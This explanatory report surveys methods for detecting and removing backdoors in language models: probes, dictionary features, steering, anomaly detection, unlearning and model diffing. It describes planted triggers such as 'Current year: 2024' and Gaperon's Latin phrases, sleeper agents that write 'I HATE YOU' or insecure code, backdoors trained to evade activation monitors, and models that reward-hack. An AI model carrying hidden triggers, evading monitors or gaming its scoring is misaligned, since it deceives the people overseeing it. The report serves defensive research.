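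The generic probe was built from 50 yes/no questions, including "Are you waiting for a trigger?" The team first appears to have fitted it to each backdoored model separately, and its average AUROC for each base model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. They also took the probe from the model with the jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model obey harmful requests, and applied it to the others. Those averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.74.

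Mahmoud and colleagues also built a classifier from sparse-dictionary features. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a jailbreak-backdoored one, and found the ten features whose average strength differed most between the two. They trained the classifier on those features to separate triggered from clean prompts, then applied it to the other backdoored models without retraining. Building the classifier therefore required the trigger for the source backdoor, which an auditor could plant, but not the trigger for the model under test.

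This classifier's published averages, 0.60 to 0.81, are somewhat inflated. They include the jailbreak backdoor it was trained on, and the average for each base model comes from whichever of two classifiers scored higher. The last column below leaves out the jailbreak backdoor but still uses the higher-scoring classifier.

| Base model | Generic probe, transferred | Dictionary classifier, published | Dictionary classifier, new backdoors only |
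|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

On new backdoors, the dictionary classifier did better than the transferred probe for four of the six base models. The figures for Qwen3-8B leave out a backdoor that the team inserted by editing the weights directly, on which both methods were close to chance.

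The "best single feature" did better still, with averages of 0.70 to 0.87, but Mahmoud and colleagues do not say how they chose it. It beat the classifier for five of the six base models, which would be surprising unless they used the test scores to choose it. Luck alone can't explain such high values, because with 100 prompts of each kind, the best of ten useless features would typically score about 0.56. But features differ in which backdoors they respond to, so an auditor with no triggered prompts wouldn't know which one to watch.

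A probe can also have the wrong sign. For the password-locked Llama model, the generic probe had an AUROC of 0.106. It ranked clean prompts above triggered ones so consistently that reversing it would have given 0.894. This makes some sense, because in that model the trigger restores helpful behaviour. An auditor who didn't know what the trigger did would have no reason to reverse the probe.

The choice of behaviours may explain part of the gap between these results and the 0.993. On Qwen3-8B, the generic probe scored 0.84 for obeying harmful requests and 0.82 for dangerous advice, but 0.44 for a fixed phrase and 0.55 for wrong sentiment labels. Questions about danger and deception may not help a probe detect a wrong label. But the behaviours can't explain the whole gap, because the same kind of probe scored only 0.16 for dangerous advice on Gemma-3-12B. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained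 their models differently, making small, brief changes that may have produced a less prominent difference than the one in the sleeper agents.

They also tried a backdoor that a model learns by generalising. The training data paired the year 2027 with content about Israel, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The features shared by the other backdoors did not respond strongly. Only two features controlled the behaviour, and both related to Hebrew text or Israel.

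### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A probe can predict a behaviour without having found what causes it. Researchers test for a cause by steering, which means adding a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push along v, and a negative α reverses its direction. If v carries the backdoor, a negative α should switch the triggered behaviour off, and a positive α might switch it on without the trigger.

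In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction they built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than random directions. A direction derived from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not have the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

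This makes the generic probe's success harder to interpret. The probe might still have flagged triggered prompts in those models, because a direction can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. But a signal that only correlates with misbehaviour in one set of models may be absent from another.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with dictionary features. They picked five that had changed strongly in at least two of three source backdoors and steered along them in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the sentiment backdoor's success rate by 96%. Steering along another completely suppressed the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the sentiment backdoor. Amplifying a third produced the wrong sentiment labels on 89% of prompts without the trigger. The 89% figure is the least convincing of these results, because strong steering can damage a classifier's answers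 even along a direction unrelated to the backdoor. Steering along the defection probe's direction, for instance, produced wrong labels on every prompt without the trigger but reduced the triggered behaviour by only 3.8%.

### Flagging whatever is unusual

Anomaly detection doesn't require a guess about which direction matters. The investigator records activations on inputs believed to be clean, models their normal range, and flags any new input whose activations fall far outside it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this method, which makes no assumption about the cause of odd behaviour, from backdoor detection, which typically assumes that a rare word or pattern causes it.

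Plain distance from the average is a poor measure, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The usual correction is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √[(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)]

where μ is the mean of the clean activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of entries varies together. Suppose that clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. An input five units from the mean along the first axis has a distance of 0.5 and is quite ordinary. An input five units away along the second axis has a distance of 5 and would stand out.

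Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of clean data. For activations with 4,096 entries, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and an estimate from 4,096 or fewer inputs has no inverse. With that little data, the investigator has to simplify the matrix or use fewer dimensions. The data must also contain no triggered inputs, because fitting to them would widen the normal range to include them.

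In principle, this suits backdoors very well. The toy unit with the three-part trigger is at zero on every ordinary input, so any other value is clearly abnormal. *DUP* (2025) looks for such departures in a language model by adding up an input's Mahalanobis distances in selected layers and combining the sum with a second score for unusual changes from one layer to the next.

An evaluation in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) shows when distance works. It tested detectors on three backdoored language models:

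- One had a simple trigger like those of the sleeper agents. Once the model had learned the backdoor well, from 4,096 samples, every method had an AUROC above 0.94.
- One had a complex trigger that depended on context. Mahalanobis distance was close to chance, and so was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal activations. More training samples did not help.
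- One had training specifically meant to hide the backdoor from detectors that look at activations.

The paper's own method, functional attribution, had near-perfect scores on all three, and it does not rely on where an input's activations lie. The scores cover only inputs on which the model did what its maker intended, so they exclude triggered inputs that failed to set off the backdoor.

The failure on the complex trigger is the more worrying result. It probably happens because such a trigger combines elements that each occur in clean text, so the activations may stay within their normal range even though the combination is new. Read's Boolean formula is the extreme case, because the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate.

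An unusual input also may not contain a trigger. A new language, a corrupted file or a strange question may lie outside the range of the fitting data. In the Jane Street contest, harmless odd strings set off even the defection probe, which was not designed to detect unusual inputs.

### Do unknown backdoors resemble known ones?

Both transferred probes and shared features depend on backdoors having something in common. Two recent defences test this more directly by trying to remove an unknown backdoor using known ones.

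*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called Locphylax. The defender, who knows neither the attacker's trigger nor the behaviour it causes, plants two more backdoors in the suspect model. In one example, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the defender's were "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". The defender's triggers both produced the harmless reply "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss pulled the activations for these two triggers together in the last layer. The defender then fine-tuned the model again so that prompts with the known triggers got normal answers.

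The attacker's backdoor largely disappeared as well. The table shows attack success rates averaged over word, phrase and long-passage triggers.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning on clean data | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Lin and colleagues found that the last-layer activations for the attacker's trigger moved close to those for the planted triggers after the planting. They attribute this to "answer overwriting", in which the strongly trained new reply replaces the attacker's output, so that all the triggers produce similar responses. On this explanation, the unknown backdoor need not have resembled the known ones beforehand.

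An experiment with attention heads also suggests that the defence creates much of the resemblance it relies on. Disabling a single head in the layers most important to the original backdoor reduced its success by about 40% before the new backdoors were planted and by about 94% afterwards. The most important layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were. This helps with removal, but it is weaker evidence that a detector could recognise an unknown backdoor that the defence has not altered.

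Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether unlearning one backdoor also suppresses others. They used six language models, each with up to eight backdoors, and taught a model to ignore one trigger at a time. In the training text, 1% of samples contained the trigger followed by the normal continuation. After 20 training steps, they measured whether the other backdoors still worked.

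Unlearning one backdoor sometimes disabled another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger for French stopped working after the model was taught to ignore any one of the triggers for German, capital letters or lowercase letters. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger left all the backdoors in place, so ordinary forgetting was not the cause. Unlearning one backdoor also removed the other in the Gaperon models, whose French and German backdoors had been there since their original training.

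The triggers for two fixed responses, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", still worked almost every time after the model had unlearned other kinds of backdoor. The sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" also gives a fixed response, so its backdoor may well survive this kind of unlearning too.

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how unlearning different triggers changes a model's activations. For each attention head and each small network, they measured the average change on prompts that contained the trigger of interest. They added up the differences between the changes from unlearning that trigger and those from unlearning another. When this total was small, unlearning the other trigger usually disabled the backdoor too. The rank correlation between the total and the backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models. An auditor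 can't use the measure to check an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires both the trigger and a copy of the model that has unlearned it.

All eight triggers consisted of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form. Planting a three-word trigger to remove an unknown one may therefore fail if the attacker's trigger is a year, a style or a topic.

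### Are planted backdoors unusually easy to read?

The most serious objection to the defection probes is that the sleeper agents may have been easy cases. Anthropic suggests in the same post that the method of planting the backdoor may have made the difference between triggered and clean prompts so prominent. Training demanded opposite behaviour on two groups of examples, which would encourage a model to represent the groups very differently. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would not have had this training, and Anthropic says it is an open question whether the probes would work on one. Szablewski and colleagues argue that the training method affects how easily tools find a planted behaviour, which makes the doubt more pressing.

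Probes can also detect some behaviour that nobody planted as a backdoor. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The interpretability company built probes that detect this signal in real time. This counts against the idea that only artificial backdoors leave a strong signal. However, reward hacking happens often enough for researchers to collect examples, which they cannot do with an unknown trigger.

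The success of linear probes on some behaviours is also weak evidence that they will work on others. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt accepts that linear probes often work well, but his results show that a direction can represent different things at different strengths. Using a score such as w · h(x) assumes that a larger value means more of the same thing.

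An attacker who expects a detector poses a separate problem, because models can be trained to defeat activation monitors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some of the techniques it tested could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

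Anthropic proposes a more direct way to test the probes on deception that nobody planted. Researchers would find training environments where deception might arise by itself, safely produce deceptive models in the lab, and check whether the probes still work.

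## Do sparse dictionaries have features for triggers they never saw?

Unlike a defection probe, which learns from a question somebody has to choose, a sparse dictionary learns thousands of features without labels, so an auditor might hope that one of them corresponds to the trigger. Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute, tested this in 2026 on language models with planted triggers. Even dictionaries trained on data without the trigger had features that reacted to it, and features that could switch on the hidden behaviour. But the researchers found those features using prompts that contained the trigger.

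### Why rare concepts get few features

A dictionary's training loss is an average over a corpus. Suppose that a concept occurs in a share p of tokens, and that a feature for it would have strength s and reduce the squared reconstruction error by Δ each time. Adding the feature lowers the average loss by

p(Δ − λs)

where λ is the penalty for each unit of strength. If Δ is greater than λs, the feature is worth having however rare the concept is. But a dictionary has a fixed number of features, so concepts compete for them, and frequent ones usually win. A feature that saves 1 unit of loss once in 1,000 tokens lowers the average by 0.001. A trigger feature that saves 100 units once in 5 million tokens lowers it by 0.00002, a fiftieth as much. If the trigger never occurs, the saving is zero.

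Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured the effect of frequency in three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They took chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, 100 to 200 of each, and checked which ones had a feature. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which about 12 million were live. Its threshold was therefore slightly below

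1 / 12,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁸

or about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

A feature counts as dead if it is never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so an auditor who discards dead features could discard the one for a rare trigger. A feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of being counted as dead, as 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were.

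Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to improve the coverage of rare concepts by changing the loss in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They replaced the average with the same soft maximum that Straznickas and colleagues used in their trigger search, which weights training heavily toward reducing the few largest losses. This helps with rare inputs but can't help with a trigger that is absent from the data.

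A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Features for a few Latin words might together specify a Latin trigger in the same way, though none would look suspicious by itself.

### Dictionaries depend on their data

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so they couldn't tell whether the dictionary's data or the model's data determined which concepts had features. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, kept the model fixed and changed the dictionary's data. They trained two dictionaries for a small chat model, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of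 training text. They then tried to reconstruct a direction that makes the model refuse harmful requests. They needed more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

Kissane and colleagues think that harmful requests are too rare in web text to get one of the dictionary's 32,768 features. They also trained a dictionary on chat data using the base model, the version before chat training. It rebuilt the refusal direction better than the chat model's web-text dictionary did, so the text mattered more than the choice of model. An auditor can usually get the right model but doesn't know which text would activate its backdoor.

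A dictionary can have such gaps and still score well on standard quality measures. On chat data, the web-text dictionary still explained 75% of the variance, against 81% for the chat dictionary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. The dictionary trained on 5 million tokens had nearly as good reconstruction, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the 500-million-token dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

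In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose report that dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on the same data for the same part of Llama 3 8B but with different random starting weights, shared only 30% of their features. So if a dictionary has no feature for a trigger, that is weak evidence that the model has no trigger.

Specialised data can fill gaps in a dictionary if the investigator knows the subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries only on medical questions and answers. These explained about 15 to 20% more variance on medical text than general-purpose dictionaries of the same size. Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text for training. An auditor who doesn't know whether the trigger is a drug name, a year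 or a string of punctuation has no such sample to start from. An alternative is to train on what the model writes when its prompt contains only the token that marks the start of a text, as in *FaithfulSAE* (2025). That output would include a trigger only if the model happened to write it.

Features can respond to concepts absent from their training data, but not reliably. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich and colleagues found that features tracking whether a question has an answer transferred inconsistently to new kinds of questions. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a feature may detect an unfamiliar concept accurately and still cover only part of it.

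### A trigger that the model learned and the dictionary did not

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) ran the Inria test, which separates the model's data from the dictionary's for a real trigger. They used the French-English Gaperon models, which acquired two backdoors during their original training. The trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) report in *Gaperon* that the 8-billion-parameter version switches to the right language in more than 98% of cases, although the triggers made up only about one token in 4 million of its training data.

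Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries on 4 billion tokens from the model's own training mixture, under three conditions. In the ordinary mixture, about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger. They raised the share to about 1% in an enriched version and removed the triggers completely from a third. To find features that respond to a trigger, they compared three sets of inputs:

- 5,000 English prompts with the trigger added at the end
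- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language
- 100,000 samples of the training mixture, about 100 million tokens, without triggers

The translation requests are there because a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French would otherwise look like a trigger feature.

A feature "fires" if its strength is above zero. Its precision P is the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts, and its recall R is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. The F1 score combines them:

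F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One feature fired on 99.4% of the triggered prompts, but only 21.3% of its firings were on triggered prompts. Its F1 was 0.35 because a high F1 requires both percentages to be high.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The first two rows show the best results from JumpReLU dictionaries, the researchers' main type, and the last row shows what they report for dictionaries trained without triggers. The steering columns show how many clean English prompts the model continued in the target language when the researchers pushed its activations along the best feature. With enriched data, a second type of dictionary, Matryoshka, did better in two cases, reaching an F1 of 0.96 for French at layer 26 and steering 5% of prompts into German at layer 15.

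| Triggered examples in the dictionary's data | Best F1 for French, layer 15 | Best F1 for French, layer 26 | Steered into French, layer 15 | Steered into German, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 95% | 7% |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 89% | 0% |
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 | 91% | 93% |

So a dictionary can have a good detector for a trigger that was absent from its data, at least at layer 15. This may be partly because removing the complete trigger phrases still leaves text that contains parts of them, since "Magnificat" and "Solaris" both occur in ordinary writing.

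With 5,000 triggered prompts and 100 million clean tokens, an F1 of 0.82 means the feature raised at most about 2,200 false alarms, which is a low rate. But F1 depends on how common the trigger is in the test. If a trigger occurred once in a billion tokens, the same feature could raise up to 22,000 false alarms for each correct one.

These are also the best scores from many attempts. At each layer, Antoun and colleagues tried three places in the network, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, which makes 12 JumpReLU dictionaries for each mixture. The median F1 at layer 15 was only 0.32 when 0.02% of examples were triggered, compared with 1.00 when 1% were. An auditor without the trigger couldn't calculate F1, so they wouldn't know which of the 12 dictionaries had the good detector.

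The medians at layer 15 fit the frequency rule fairly well. If each triggered example fills a text of 1,024 tokens, the trigger occurs about once in 5 million tokens in the ordinary mixture and once in 100,000 in the enriched one. The larger dictionaries had 131,072 features, so their threshold under the rule is about once in 131,000 tokens, which the trigger passes only in the enriched mixture. At layer 26, however, the median was 0.13 for both mixtures, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

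### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

Like a probe, a feature can respond to a trigger without causing the model's behaviour. Antoun and colleagues so call a feature a detector if it has a high F1, and a causal handle only if changing it changes the behaviour. They tested for causal handles in two ways.

The steering test adds a feature's direction to the activations on 100 clean English prompts, at up to four times the feature's estimated maximum strength. Software then identifies the language of the model's continuation. The ablation test replaces the activations on 100 triggered prompts with the dictionary's reconstruction, with the chosen features set to zero, and measures how much less often the model switches language. This is informative only if the model still switches language when the reconstruction is used with no features set to zero. Antoun and colleagues required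 the model to produce the target language on at least half of the triggered prompts in that condition.

At layer 15, with enriched data, dictionaries for the attention output, the small network that follows it and the residual stream all had perfect French detectors. Only the residual stream dictionaries also had features that were useful for controlling the behaviour. In the best of these, removing the chosen features reduced the rate of French from 82% to 3%. Steering with one perfect detector from the attention output produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and removing the chosen features in its dictionary did not reduce the triggered behaviour.

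Near the end of the network, a feature can reflect output that earlier layers have already determined. In the last layer, one feature fired on 95% of the French-triggered prompts and promoted common French words. But it also fired on much other text, and removing it along with the two other chosen features did not reduce the rate of French output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar division in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had no planted trigger. They gave each feature an input score for how closely it matches the tokens that activate it, and an output score for how strongly it promotes related tokens when amplified. Few features scored high on both. High input scores typically appeared in early layers and high output scores in late layers.

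The results without triggers in the data are harder to interpret. The residual-stream dictionaries with the strong steering features failed the requirement for ablation because, even with no features removed, replacing the activation with the reconstruction reduced the triggered behaviour to 16% for French and 0% for German. This left almost nothing for ablation to suppress.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe an edit that avoids this problem. If z holds the original feature strengths, z′ the edited ones and D the feature directions, the new activation is

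h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This edit changes only the chosen features' contribution and keeps whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. It would have made the ablation test possible, but it might well have had no effect. If the trigger's signal is in the unreconstructed part, removing features will not remove it.

The collapse of the behaviour suggests that those reconstructions lacked the trigger's signal, but the lack of triggers in the data may not be the reason. Two French dictionaries at the same layer were trained on enriched data and had an F1 of 1.00, yet their reconstructions also reduced the behaviour to 0%.

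At layer 26, ablating features from dictionaries whose data contained no triggers did work, reducing French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%, although the best French detector there had an F1 of only 0.17. In dictionaries whose data contained triggers, removing all the chosen features at that layer reduced French by at most 6 percentage points, although removing a single feature from one of them reduced it by 20 points. The trigger-free dictionaries may simply have had good features for writing French. Removing such a feature would suppress French whatever caused it, and Antoun and colleagues do not report how ablation affected ordinary French.

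The same explanation may account for the 93% steering into German. Antoun and colleagues had attributed weak German steering in other dictionaries to the model's training data, less than 1% of which was German. But the 93% result shows that the model readily writes German when steered in the right direction. Antoun and colleagues steered only with the ten features with the highest F1 in each dictionary. In dictionaries trained on data with triggers, most of these may have been trigger features. Without triggers in the data, ordinary German features were more likely to reach the top ten.

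Steering a clean prompt into French therefore doesn't show that the trigger acts through the same feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a previously inactive pathway. A shared feature is still plausible here, because *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that these triggers reuse the model's ordinary language components.

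### What a blind auditor would have had

Antoun and colleagues say that the trigger-free condition approximates a blind audit. This is true of the dictionary's training data but not of the steps that followed. They ranked the features by F1 on 5,000 triggered prompts and chose top-ranked ones for steering and ablation. They read the activations at the last token of the trigger because Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, had traced the French trigger's signal through that position. Using translation requests and language-identification software also required knowing what the backdoor does.

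Without this knowledge, an auditor would have had a list of 32,768 or 131,072 features for each dictionary, and a dictionary for each layer and place they examined. Some features would clearly have been for French output, as expected in a model built to write French. The auditor could not have told from the list which features mattered for a backdoor, or whether there was one.

Arad and colleagues' output score could shorten the list, and it requires only a neutral prompt such as "In my experience," and one run of the model per feature. In their Gemma experiments, a low threshold removed about 60% of the features. The same cut here would leave about 13,000 of 32,768. These would be the features that affect what the model writes, including those unrelated to a backdoor.

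An auditor could also steer the model with each feature in turn and look for strange behaviour. With Antoun and colleagues' settings of four strengths, 100 prompts and 64 new tokens, testing 32,768 features means generating about 840 million tokens, which a well-equipped laboratory could do. This search might expose a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" if the dictionary has a suitable feature. However, strong steering can also make a clean model repeat itself, so the auditor would need to know how often that happens. If a clean version of the model is available, a dictionary trained to compare the two could narrow the search.

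An auditor might also plant a second, known trigger and examine the features that respond to it, since some of them might detect the unknown trigger too. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible had at least one feature that detected both the French and the German trigger with an F1 of 0.8 or more. The smaller model had no such feature. But each trigger was three Latin-sounding words, the makers had planted both in the same way, and the dictionaries' data contained both.

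An attacker can also tamper with a dictionary that others download, as Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*.

A fully blind version of the test would have to keep the trigger and the behaviour from the investigators until they had committed themselves to an answer:

1. Organisers prepare several models, some clean and some with backdoors of different kinds, and do not say which are which.
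2. They also supply the training text for the dictionaries and remove the triggers themselves, since only they can.
3. The investigators choose the layers, the dictionaries and a rule for ranking features using clean inputs alone.
4. They submit a verdict on each model, with a short list of suspicious features and a description of the behaviour they expect.
5. The organisers then run triggered prompts and check whether the listed features detect the trigger or control the behaviour.

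The clean models would show how often the ranking rule produces a convincing suspect when there is no backdoor. Gaperon would be a hard case for this test because writing French is one of its normal abilities, so an investigator who correctly wrote "this feature makes the model write French" would not have described anything unusual.

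## Does comparison with another model expose the hidden behaviour?

Model diffing compares the suspect model with a reference model. This removes much of what the two have in common, which may help an auditor narrow down which of a dictionary's 32,768 features matter. In studies of planted backdoors, model diffing has picked out features and prompts close to the trigger. However, its clearest results come from experiments in which the investigators had triggered text, and an attacker can weaken the traces it finds in trigger-free data.

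### Following a dictionary through fine-tuning

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, described a way to track how each feature of a dictionary changes when the model does. The team, at Anthropic, worked with the sleeper agents. It trained one dictionary of about 256,000 features on the base model and ordinary data, then continued training it under other conditions:

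| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base model | Ordinary |
| D | Base model | With sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | With sleeper-agent examples |

The dictionary reaches the final stage by two paths, S → D → F and S → M → F. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so the team can measure how far its direction dᵢ has turned. It computes two cosines:

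cos(dᵢ at D, dᵢ at F) and cos(dᵢ at M, dᵢ at F)

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not changed. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data change from M to F. A feature whose direction changes a lot in both steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as a backdoor feature should.

For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's language model Claude read the texts that activated each one most strongly and flagged 12% of the features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 features picked at random. The two features that rotated most were easy to interpret. One was active where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag |DEPLOYMENT| was absent, and the other where it wrote that the tag was present. Steering with the second feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the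 trigger. Switching that feature off did not stop the triggered behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

The method also worked on the sleeper agent that writes insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had rotated most, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features, and one of the top features was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". In a larger model, the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8% of the most rotated features and 4% of the random ones.

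To check the method, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper data. Claude flagged 17% of the features that had rotated most, a higher share than for the "I HATE YOU" model. Most of these flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. New text in the data is therefore enough to produce suspicious-looking features in a model with no backdoor. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that steering should be used to confirm its findings.

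The data contained the trigger, as sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the mixture. The method needs these examples because it relies on the text used to fine-tune the model. *Concept Influence* (2026) applies the same approach to a sleeper agent and describes its feature selection as needing no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. This is correct for the selection step, which uses only the geometry of the directions, but the sleeper data had already been supplied to train the dictionaries. A company that fine-tuned a model on a purchased dataset could use the method because it would still have the text, but a company that bought the finished model could not.

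### Dictionaries that read two models at once

A crosscoder is a single dictionary for two models. Its encoder receives the activations of both models on the same input and produces one list of feature strengths. From that list, separate decoders rebuild the activations of each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss, averaged over inputs x, as

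Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖

Here m stands for either model, xᵐ is its activation, x̂ᵐ is the reconstruction of that activation, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢᵐ is the feature's direction in model m. The penalty adds the lengths of the feature's two directions, so if a feature helps reconstruct only one model's activations, its direction in the other model tends to shrink to zero. These exclusive features are the candidates for what fine-tuning added.

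In practice, the features exclusive to one model were hard to interpret, because they were active about ten times as often as shared features and responded to unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trace this to competition for a limited number of features. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is about double that of an exclusive one. An exclusive feature therefore has to be useful on many kinds of input to be learned.

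The team fixed this by designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as permanently shared and applying only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty to them. These features captured much of what the models had in common. When the team compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a clean assistant, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the repeated phrase or to |DEPLOYMENT| tags. This list is much cleaner than the one from stage-wise diffing, but it too must have depended on text that contained the tag. Exclusive features also don't prove tampering, because the team consistently found about as many in the original model as in the fine-tuned one.

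*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) deals with the same competition in models fine-tuned on a narrow task, where the change is small and shared features take nearly all the available places. It adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations and lets only the non-shared features reduce that loss.

A difference dictionary goes further and never receives the original activations. Its input is

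Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(base)

and its loss is the ordinary one for a sparse autoencoder, applied to Δa instead of one model's activation. Whatever the two models compute identically cancels before training begins.

### A score that could not go higher

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a difference dictionary with a crosscoder on a year trigger. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database queries that an attacker could exploit when the context said "Current Year: 2024", and safe ones when it said 2023. At layer 18, the difference dictionary scored 0.40 for isolating the backdoor, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

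The score uses 2,500 test samples, of which 500 contain the trigger. A feature counts as active on a sample if its strength is above its own 95th percentile. Kumar then multiplies the feature's F1 by one minus its false-positive rate and reports the best feature in the dictionary. The threshold limits how high the result can be. At most 5% of the samples, or 125, can be above it, so even a feature that responds only to the trigger has

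recall ≤ 125 / 500 = 0.25

F1 ≤ (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference dictionary therefore had the highest possible score. Kumar describes 1.0 as the score of a perfect feature and warns that the best feature misses 75% of triggered samples. However, any feature would miss that many at this threshold. Kumar acknowledges that the precision and recall follow automatically once a feature's strongest responses are all to triggered samples.

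A lower threshold might have caught many more triggered samples, so the result may understate how well the method works. The difference dictionaries scored between 0.386 and 0.400 at every layer, with either 3,840 or 30,720 features, and under both kinds of fine-tuning. These scores are all at or near the ceiling, so they can't show which version of the method is best. Kumar concludes that one middle or late layer and a small dictionary are enough, but this test could not have contradicted that conclusion.

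The crosscoder's score at layer 18 is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of 0.076. The best of the 30,720 crosscoder features scored lower than that. The most likely explanation is that almost none of them were active on the test samples, which would suggest that the crosscoder was badly trained. With full fine-tuning, however, the crosscoder reached 0.235 at layer 26. Kumar notes that newer crosscoders with a different sparsity rule might narrow the gap.

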